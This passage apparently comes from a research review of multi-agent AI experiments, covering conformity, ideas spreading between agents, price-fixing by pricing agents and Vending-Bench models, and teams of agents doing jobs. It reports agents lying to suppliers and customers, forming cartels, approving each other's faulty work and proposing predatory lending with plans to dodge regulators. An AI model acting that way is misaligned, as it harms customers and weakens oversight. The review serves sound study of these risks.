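Temporary pressure can also have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. On one question about gender, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the opinion that those agents had imposed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change its opinion. A manipulator might not need real agents, since a list of invented peers could have the same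 effect.

The test is probably close to a worst case. The prompt gave agents only a list of opinions, with no reasons, memory or task, so they had little to go on except the majority. Most of the questions also had no answer an agent could check. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), six models that could reliably solve a set of tasks gave in to a group's wrong answer only 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which a unanimous group misjudged the length of a line. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Conformity is therefore likely to matter most for questions of taste, value or uncertain judgement.

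### Agents that act alike

Copies of a model can make the same choice without seeing what the others do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several examples from experiments with Claude models. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave a branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to each other first.

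Agents can cause harm when they make identical decisions about shared resources. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

That run is weaker evidence that the agents are alike than the branch names are. Flooding a shared service is a prisoner's dilemma, so very different agents might have done the same. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a mixed group, which would be needed to separate the effect of similarity from that of incentives. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

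### Knowing whom to believe

A group whose members have different information also has the problem of pooling it. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" tasks. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about the first candidate, and each also knows one different good thing about the second. To each person, the first candidate leads by three to one, but if they pooled what they knew, the second would lead by four to three.

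Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed the options and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is below chance, because the facts that all the agents shared favored the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing the facts rather than at judging them. Human groups make the same mistake, since they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

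In the opposite kind of test, an agent had to notice that a source was lying. It made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four sources that covered overlapping parts of the truth. One source lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but false reports would eventually contradict honest ones. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

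An agent that became more suspicious of everyone would do better against the liar but might ignore a colleague who had the one decisive fact. People handle this problem with institutions such as courts, reputations and peer review, and Anthropic points out that agents don't have equivalents yet. The liar in the test was also an easy case, because it followed a script and lied at a constant rate, whereas a clever liar would be honest until a lie was worth telling.

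### Ideas that spread between agents

An agent that believes others too easily can also pass on what it hears. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to spread them. They set six agents to work on a coding project for 30 turns each. One agent had instructions to promote an idea and could only send messages. Some ideas were mostly harmless, such as devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI systems should dominate people. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if it clearly argued for the idea in its own memory file by the end.

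Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents that adopted the idea abandoned their work and wrote scripts to keep the message going, although truly harmful actions were rare. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other member of the team.

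In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the meeting except what they had saved in files. Some ideas survived ten such meetings, but many changed. One claim about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. If an infected agent converts one in ten of the agents it meets, the idea can keep spreading only if each infected agent meets more than ten others. Most teams today are too small for that, but a large agent market might not be.

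Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved ideas over many generations to spread as well as possible among agents. Their results therefore show what a determined attacker might achieve against a few models rather than how often such ideas arise by themselves. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to these ideas, but someone has to think to include the warning. The researchers conclude that the danger is real but limited for now.

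### What a demonstration can't establish

Some simulations attract attention even though they are not controlled experiments. In September 2026 Emergence, a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, released results from Emergence World 2. Barkley (2026) described the simulation for Bloomberg in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. The company ran seven identical simulated worlds for 16 days, each with different agents, and introduced shocks such as phishing attacks. Agents accepted false information, tried to hide what they were doing and voted to "kill" another agent.

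Barkley mentions no repeat runs and no comparison world without the shocks, so nobody can tell whether the agents voted as they did because of the model, the shocks, the rules of the world or chance. In the fishery study, agents almost always voted against removing a member. Those agents may have been kinder, or their rules may have made removal harder. Only repeated runs that changed one of these at a time could show which. A company that sells AI applications also has a commercial reason to publicise dramatic results. The demonstration suggests behaviour worth testing, but it doesn't show how often that behaviour occurs or what causes it.

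### From identical copies to mixed groups

Many of the controlled studies are limited because they used groups of identical copies. Huynh and colleagues tested how much this matters by mixing two models in the same group in 1,500 of their games. Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, so one missing contribution in the last round was enough to make the group fail.

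Mixing models could also help. Groups made up only of Qwen3-235B agents almost always failed, but five of these agents succeeded in most games when joined by a single Grok 4.20 agent, which overpaid. Experiments with copies of one model therefore don't err in a consistent direction, so researchers can't correct the results by assuming that real groups will be somewhat more or less cooperative.

The results also depended on which other agents the agents compared themselves with. When the researchers simulated a population of six agents that copied whichever model earned more, the model that paid least came to dominate. When the risk was 90%, groups in this simulation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed between tables, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when the risk was moderate or high.

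Conformity may be just as hard to predict in mixed groups. Given the words "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. Flint and colleagues didn't put the models together, so their results don't show which word a mixed group would choose. Matching human averages also doesn't guarantee that agents make decisions as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that model agents and people had similar overall cooperation in a repeated dilemma, even though the agents followed different rules in responding to their neighbours.

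How much this matters depends on the system. Identical copies are a reasonable model of a team or swarm that one company runs, like the OpenAI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, though its members may have different instructions. A market where several companies' agents trade is closer to the mixed games of Tewolde and colleagues. Those games involved six models and at most three players at a time, and every agent knew the rules and was told to maximise its own points.

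## Experiments on agents that set prices and trade

Market experiments have an advantage over most of the games in the previous section because economic theory predicts both the price sellers would reach if they competed and the price they would choose if one company owned them all. Researchers can compare the agents' prices with these two benchmarks to see how far competition has broken down, but they need further tests to find out why.

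### How a pricing experiment works

In a typical experiment, a few agents each act as a seller, and a simple program simulates the buyers. In every round, each agent sees the earlier prices and its own profits and sets a new price. The program then works out how many units each seller sells. The researcher chooses the costs and the demand, and so can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices.

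In the earlier example of two sellers, every buyer went to the cheaper one. Many experiments use a gentler rule, because some customers prefer a particular brand even if it costs more. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 a unit. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 96 − 10p + 6r units, so its profit is

(p − 10)(96 − 10p + 6r).

This profit is largest when p = (196 + 6r)/20. The competitive price, at which each seller is already giving its best reply to the other, is 14. A single owner of both sellers would charge 17.

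| Price both sellers charge | Units each sells | Profit each earns | Share of the possible extra profit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 14 (competitive) | 40 | 160 | 0% |
| 15 | 36 | 180 | 56% |
| 16 | 32 | 192 | 89% |
| 17 (monopoly) | 28 | 196 | 100% |
| 18 | 24 | 192 | 89% |

Economists often report the last column, which measures how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers have captured. This measure can make the sellers look closer to monopoly than their prices do. At a price of 16, they are two-thirds of the way to the monopoly price but have 89% of the extra profit. They would also have 89% at 18, which is above the monopoly price, so a good study reports prices as well as profits.

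High prices are also not enough to show collusion. If both sellers charge 17, either could cut its price to 15 and earn 240 for one round, while the other's profit would fall to 112. The threat of a price war may stop them, as in the theory of repeated competition, or neither agent may have found out that a price cut is profitable. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the other responds.

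### Simple learning programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran this test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), which became the starting point for much of the later work. Their sellers used Q-learning, an old and simple method of learning by trial and reward. The program keeps a table with one entry for each price it could charge in each situation, where a situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged in the last round. The entry estimates the long-run profit from that choice. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

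new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is again the discount factor. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random, less often as time goes on. The method includes no instruction to cooperate, and the programs can't send messages. But because each program can respond to the last round's prices, it can learn to charge less after its rival cuts its price.

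With two sellers, the programs captured about 85% of the extra profit in the main version of the experiment. When the researchers forced one program to undercut, the other cut its price too, and both then climbed back towards their old prices over the next several rounds. The theory of collusion predicts this pattern, which is also good evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting rather than reached a high price by chance.

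The share of the extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,000 years, so a real company would have to train such a program in a simulation first. The program might then meet rivals that behave differently from the simulated ones. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that how stable the high prices are depends on when the sellers move and what they can observe.

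### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, because its training data includes text about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running on GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Each agent could see past rounds and leave notes for itself. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

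The wording of the instructions affected how much the agents charged. Every version told the agent to seek the highest long-run profit. One added that it should not undermine profitability, and another reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher ones. Fish and colleagues traced part of the difference to the agents' concern about price wars. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without thinking about collusion, and might never learn that it had raised prices for customers.

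Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and chose quantities rather than prices. The firms remembered earlier rounds and came to specialise in different products, even though they couldn't talk to each other. As a result, fewer firms seriously competed to sell each product. A regulator who watched only for matching prices would miss this, because a product might have only one seller, leaving no other price to compare.

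In 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups by putting three to eight agents in one market, each with a wholesale price of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. In some experiments, the agents had a private channel. In the first round, one of them wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and proposed agreeing on who would serve which niche. By round three, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

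A private channel makes it much easier for sellers to settle on a price, so the quick agreement is unsurprising. It is more worrying that the agents proposed it unprompted, in words that would be plain evidence of price-fixing if human managers had written them.

Without a direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because competition also leads to identical prices, close to 10, when sellers have the same costs and buyers simply choose the lowest price. Stronger evidence would be prices well above 10, but Anthropic doesn't report the prices. It also doesn't name the model or say how many times it ran the test. Still, fast price-matching can itself support a high price, because a seller gains little by undercutting rivals who match the cut at once.

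Copies of a model can also fail to cooperate. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Acting alike can help a group keep prices up, but it can also make the whole group stop cooperating at once.

### A year of running a vending machine

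These markets are very simple, with one decision per round. *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of a benchmark from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, gives an agent more to do. It starts the agent with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, haggles over prices, stocks the machine and answers complaints. Suppliers may try to cheat it, and some go out of business.

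In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. Inc. Russia reports that the agents know their rivals are AI systems but see only human pseudonyms, so they can't tell which model they are dealing with. They can complain to the location's management, which never acts on the complaints.

In a July 2026 game, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a bottle of water that cost them $1.50. It immediately cut its price to $2.14. Water sales at the machine run by Claude Opus 5 fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the cut the next day. Sol then complained to management that Opus had broken the agreement and asked them to fine or disqualify Opus.

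Theory predicts this one-cent undercutting, but it helped customers little because they still paid $2.14. A cartel agreement can break down and leave nearly all of its price increase in place, so the number of broken agreements is a poor measure of what buyers pay.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements with rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also became a wholesaler, offering rivals discounts if they kept to the retail prices it wanted and threatening a price war if they refused. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

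Andon Labs has reported on each new generation of models since February 2026, and their conduct has not improved steadily.

| Model | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Raised the price of water to $3 with rivals | Lied to suppliers, sent rivals to expensive suppliers, lied to customers about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same as Opus 4.6 | Invented rival quotes; paid none of hundreds of refund requests |
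| GPT-5.5 | Took part in some cartels | Quoted real prices; refunded every customer |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than earlier Claude models | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Only model to start a cartel against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Lied to a supplier; planned to make a rival dependent on it |
| Claude Opus 5 | In all six games | Invented rival quotes; ignored valid refund requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
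| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |

Opus 4.6 sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a high markup to a rival that had run short. The details about Opus 4.6 come from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* and the business magazine Inc.

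The newest results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run it paid a supplier $1.35 for a soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and not received. The competing supplier matched the invented price. In another run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

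Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This definition probably misses some lies, but it makes the reported ones unlikely to be errors.

Misconduct does not seem to be necessary for high profits. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena and refunded every customer. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, has the highest average in the single-player test, at $15,515. Small differences in these averages mean little. Opus 5's average of $11,182 over five runs is only $245 above Opus 4.7's $10,937, and the reported margins of error are about $2,100 and $1,200.

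### What training had to do with it

Anthropic has named training to resist hostile agents as one reason Claude lied and formed cartels. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 that training along with material on business skills, and left both out for Opus 4.8.

The change in behaviour fits this account. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels, and that the testers found none of the deception they had seen in earlier Claude models. It also earned less. One of its failings was weak resistance to adversarial agents, as one would expect if the omitted material had taught a useful skill along with a harmful habit.

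The comparison is confounded because two versions of a model differ in many ways. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from artificial copies 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. A model that is better at spotting tests might behave better in them, although Anthropic says this awareness did not affect behaviour.

The improvement also didn't last. Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) that Fable 5 had fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of its other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In July, Opus 5 formed cartels in every game. Either these models received similar training or the habit has other sources as well. Models learn about business from human writing, much of which praises hard bargaining.

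A developer could test the explanation properly by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included this material, then running both in the same market. Without that comparison, the best reading is that the training made dishonesty more likely, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

The instructions also affect how the models behave. Andon Labs told them to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, so the test is more useful for finding out what a model will do under pressure than for estimating how an ordinary shop's agent would behave. But different models responded very differently to the same instruction, so it can't be the only cause.

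### Agents that approve each other's work

Agents can collude when checking each other's work as well as when setting prices. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied pairs of agents that earned money by approving each other's work over a long series of tasks, and report that the agents usually colluded.

If 30% of the work is faulty, a pair of agents that approves everything is paid for every piece, while a strict pair is paid for only 70%. An agent that starts rejecting its partner's faulty work also risks having its own rejected later. The threat of retaliation therefore sustains lax checking, just as the threat of a price war sustains high prices.

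Because the payment rewards approval, the result reflects the incentive as much as the models. Paying a checker more for a fault than for an approval would help, but only if someone else could confirm that the fault was real, since the checker could otherwise invent faults. Companies that plan to have agents review one another's code or accounts will face this problem even if they never pay for approvals, because a reviewer whose own work depends on a colleague's goodwill has a similar incentive to approve.

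### Agents that buy

Most pricing experiments use a fixed formula for demand. If shoppers also send agents, the way those agents choose will affect how much sellers need to compete. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research, simulates such a market. Customers' agents search for businesses that can meet a request, such as a meal with certain dishes, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, choose an offer and pay. In one set-up, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The researchers measured how much customers' purchases were worth to them, minus the price.

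Leading models came close to the best possible result, but only when the search tool gave them ideal options. Their performance dropped sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering better quality.

The habit of taking the first offer can raise prices without any collusion. In the earlier example, two sellers pay 10 a unit and charge 15, and there are 100 buyers. If each seller is first to reply to half of the buyers, and all but 10 buyers take the first offer, a seller that cuts its price to 14 wins the 10 who compare prices and keeps 45 others. Its profit falls from 250 to 220. If it instead raises its price to 16, it loses the 10 but its profit rises to 270. Undercutting by 1 raises a seller's profit only if more than a quarter of the buyers compare prices.

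Each seller in this example is responding to careless buyers, not punishing or signalling to the other, so rules against price-fixing wouldn't apply, and better buying agents would do more good. *Institutional AI* reports a related finding by Affonso (2026), who calls it "vertical tacit collusion". A platform and its sellers each learn, without an agreement, to exploit the biases of shopping agents, and their separate tactics reinforce each other at the buyer's expense.

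Trials with real goods are much rarer. Anthropic's Project Deal showed that agents can complete such trades, but the number of deals doesn't measure how well each agent bargained. If a seller would accept 30 for a snowboard and a buyer would pay up to 50, any price in between helps both. At 48, both still gain, but the seller gets 18 of the 20 units of benefit. To judge the agents, researchers would need to record both limits before bargaining starts.

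A single used snowboard also has no competitive price to compare its sale price with. Trials that sold many copies of the same product would be easier to assess, but a company would then be experimenting with its customers' money.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Most of these experiments have few sellers, which makes collusion easier. The results for Q-learning weaken as sellers are added, and Anthropic's largest market had only eight. But many real markets are also small. A town may have three petrol stations, and a traveller may have a choice of only two airlines. The experiments are more relevant to markets like these than to an online market with thousands of shops.

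Steady demand is another simplification. In the first example, a seller charging 17 expects to sell 28 units but will sell only 16 if its rival secretly cuts its price to 15. When demand never changes, the seller can infer the cut from the drop in sales. But if sales often swing by a dozen units for other reasons, it can't tell a price cut from a bad week, so it may start price wars by mistake or fail to respond to real cuts. This matters most where prices are private, as in many contracts between businesses. With public listings, an agent can see a rival's cut directly, however unpredictable demand is.

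Cartels formed in the Arena even though it is a rougher market than the pricing games. They were between models from different companies, so collusion does not require identical copies, though an agreement between different models may still be harder to maintain or may benefit one side more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines this question in markets that mix language models. Collusion also depends on which models take part. None of the three models in the September games colluded, but one of them might have joined a cartel if another had proposed it.

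The hardest question is whether high prices come from collusion or from poor learning. The forced price cut gives a good answer for Q-learning. With language models, researchers can also read messages and reasoning, and an agreement on a minimum price is strong evidence of collusion. Cases without messages are less clear, because an agent may keep its price high because it expects retaliation, copies the prices it sees, or has never tried a lower one. Buyers pay the same either way, but the difference matters to regulators and developers, since a better learner might abandon a mistaken high price but become more skilled at maintaining a collusive one.

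The researchers acknowledge that the Vending-Bench results are closer to individual observations than to a firm ranking of models. The models also knew they were in a simulation, so they might have lied as readily as a person bluffs at poker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and nobody has established that today's models do.

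## Experiments on teams of agents given a job

The vending agents in the previous section were rivals, so each had a reason to mislead the others. Agents that a company assigns to one job share a principal and a goal, so the company might expect better work without the misconduct. Researchers have tested both expectations by comparing a team with a single agent on the same job. The results depend heavily on the job and the model, but in some experiments teams caused harm that a single agent running on the same model avoided.

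### How teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated why teams often scored little better than single agents on common benchmarks. Six expert annotators sorted the failures of seven frameworks (software packages for running teams of agents) on more than 200 tasks. The later conference version expanded the collection to more than 1,600 records of team runs, but its classification is based on a close reading of 150.

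Cemri and colleagues found 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups, covering the design of the system, the agents' dealings with one another, and poor checking of the work. They call the second group "inter-agent misalignment", meaning that agents work at cross purposes, whatever the values of the underlying model. The annotators' agreement score was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so people can apply the categories consistently.

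*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the classification to teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a minority view that was correct. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third case, in which the agents settled near a midpoint, didn't fit any category cleanly.

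Such a classification helps engineers repair a team. But it is based on teams that failed, so it can't show whether a single agent would have done better on the same job.

### When extra agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), testing a single agent against four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator checks the agents' results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also exchange some messages.

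The researchers tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and limit on total computation, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation. The table shows the relative difference between each team's success rate and the single agent's. In finance, for example, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and the best team 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%.

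| Kind of work | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Analysing companies' finances | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Everyday office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

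Across all six, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied too much for the average to be very informative. The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could read news about regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and then crafting, and each step depends on the one before. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the job of checking an inventory that all the agents could already see, which left one agent to do all the necessary work.

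Because the token budget was fixed, this waste left agents with fewer tokens for the task itself. A trial used 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on average, so four agents sharing that amount would have 1,200 each before sending any messages. Centralised teams took about 28 turns per task and succeeded 46.3% of the time, while a single agent took 7 turns and succeeded 46.6% of the time. Equal budgets are a fair way to test whether cooperation itself helps, but many companies would give a team a larger budget to get an answer sooner, and the experiment doesn't measure how well that works.

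Independent teams did worst on average, failing 63% of tasks compared with 53% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grew 17-fold in these teams but only about fourfold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra work that errors created, as seen in the agents' records. Wrong answers increased far less. In the statistical analysis, this measure of error had no clear effect of its own on success.

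The study's best-known rule is that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the equation that the researchers fitted to their data, leaving minor terms aside, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b,

where b is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. The effect becomes negative when b exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

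The exact figure deserves little weight. The estimate of 0.040 has a margin of error from −0.074 to 0.155, and the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for having only six sets of tasks. There are also exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams did slightly better on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, while centralised teams did 19% worse at the command line, where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time. How easily a job splits into parts seems to be a better guide. The full equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but these came from the same six sets of tasks.

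Larger teams also ran into limits. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), whose title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later, reports a similar turning point in token use for teams building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the team's total kept rising as agents were added.

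A team of agents might help with office work, since a single agent has struggled with it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built a simulated software company with its own websites and chat system and a set of 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance and similar work. They tested one agent at a time and used another model to simulate its human colleagues. An agent earned points at checkpoints, but half of the score depended on finishing the task, so an agent with four of five points got 0.4 instead of 0.8.

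The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. These two figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points on an average task, so it often did a good part of the work but failed to finish. Extra agents might complete some of the missing parts, but they would still have to deal with colleagues. For instance, one finance task requires finding the right director and asking him about points that are unclear in the documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what agents can do in an office today.

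### Swarms on larger jobs

Kim and colleagues tested small teams on short tasks. In 2026, Anthropic gave much larger groups of Claude agents jobs too big for one agent to finish quickly.

In one Anthropic test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They all had the same instructions and could use a shared forum to divide the work and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were genuine and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each told to search a particular part of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the group with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

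That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the swarm and three for the independent agents. But the independent agents were confined to the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's finds lay outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, the swarm found about five per million tokens. Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable there, which is reasonable when one of them found only 21 flaws. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to look, which a company could also give to independent agents.

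The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. If those 21 are a fair sample of the flaws in the core code, the swarm found a little over half of them all. The real share is probably lower, because both methods are likely to find the easy flaws. The swarm's members did build tools and come to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which independent agents can't do. Anthropic predicts that coordinated search will eventually outperform uncoordinated search.

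Building software is harder to share among agents than searching for flaws, where an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. It varied the model and tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another told them which teams to form, and the third appointed an agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, and their interfaces were hard to understand.

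Anthropic measured how well the agents worked together by the share of their proposed changes that ended up in the shared program. This share fell as the swarms grew, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 agents and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files and so had few conflicts with others. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on files that others had written and still got their changes accepted. Anthropic's two measures cover only how smoothly the agents combined their work, so a swarm could do well on both while building a bad game. The test also didn't include a single agent working alone, so it can't show whether a swarm was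 worth using.

### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a team of agents keeps to the standards that the same model follows when working alone. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mostly tested Claude models. They define an AI organisation as a team of agents that have different roles, communicate and pursue a common goal.

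In ten tasks, the organisation was a consulting firm that had to write a proposal for solving a client's problem. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the final text. Each scenario was based on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so the harmful solution resembled something regulators had accused a real company of doing. The single agent received the same request with a list of the firm's roles, and had to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing a proposal.

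Another model graded every proposal once for business quality and once for ethics, on a scale of 1 to 7 that the researchers converted to 0 to 1. The business score covered six qualities that judges look for in consulting competitions, such as innovation, cost savings and a fast timetable. The grader tended to let ethics affect its business score, so the researchers added a separate line for ethics to the business rubric and ignored the result. The ethics score measured how well a proposal kept to the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how Claude should behave. The score's eight parts, adapted from that document, included discrimination, cruelty and personal freedom.

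The remaining two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager assigned work to programmers who approved each other's code.

| Task | Business score | Ethics score |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Recommend 50 news articles | Total number of views | Share of articles that are misinformation |
| Decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Average cost per patient | Share of sepsis cases missed |

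The researchers designed each task so that no program could do perfectly on both of its scores. They gave the false articles more views on average and made treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. They could score these tasks by running the finished program on new data, without using a model as a judge.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics, on average, than single agents. In one consultancy task, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. According to Shen and colleagues, the single agent recognised that the most profitable customers would be victims of predatory lending, declined to target them and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. The organisation proposed finding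 customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It added a compliance plan meant to avoid close scrutiny by regulators. The lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million over comparable conduct.

The business score in this case partly measures willingness to do what the client wanted. A consultant who refuses to exploit poor borrowers will look ineffective to a grader judging plans for profit, so a "more effective" organisation wasn't necessarily better at finding good business ideas.

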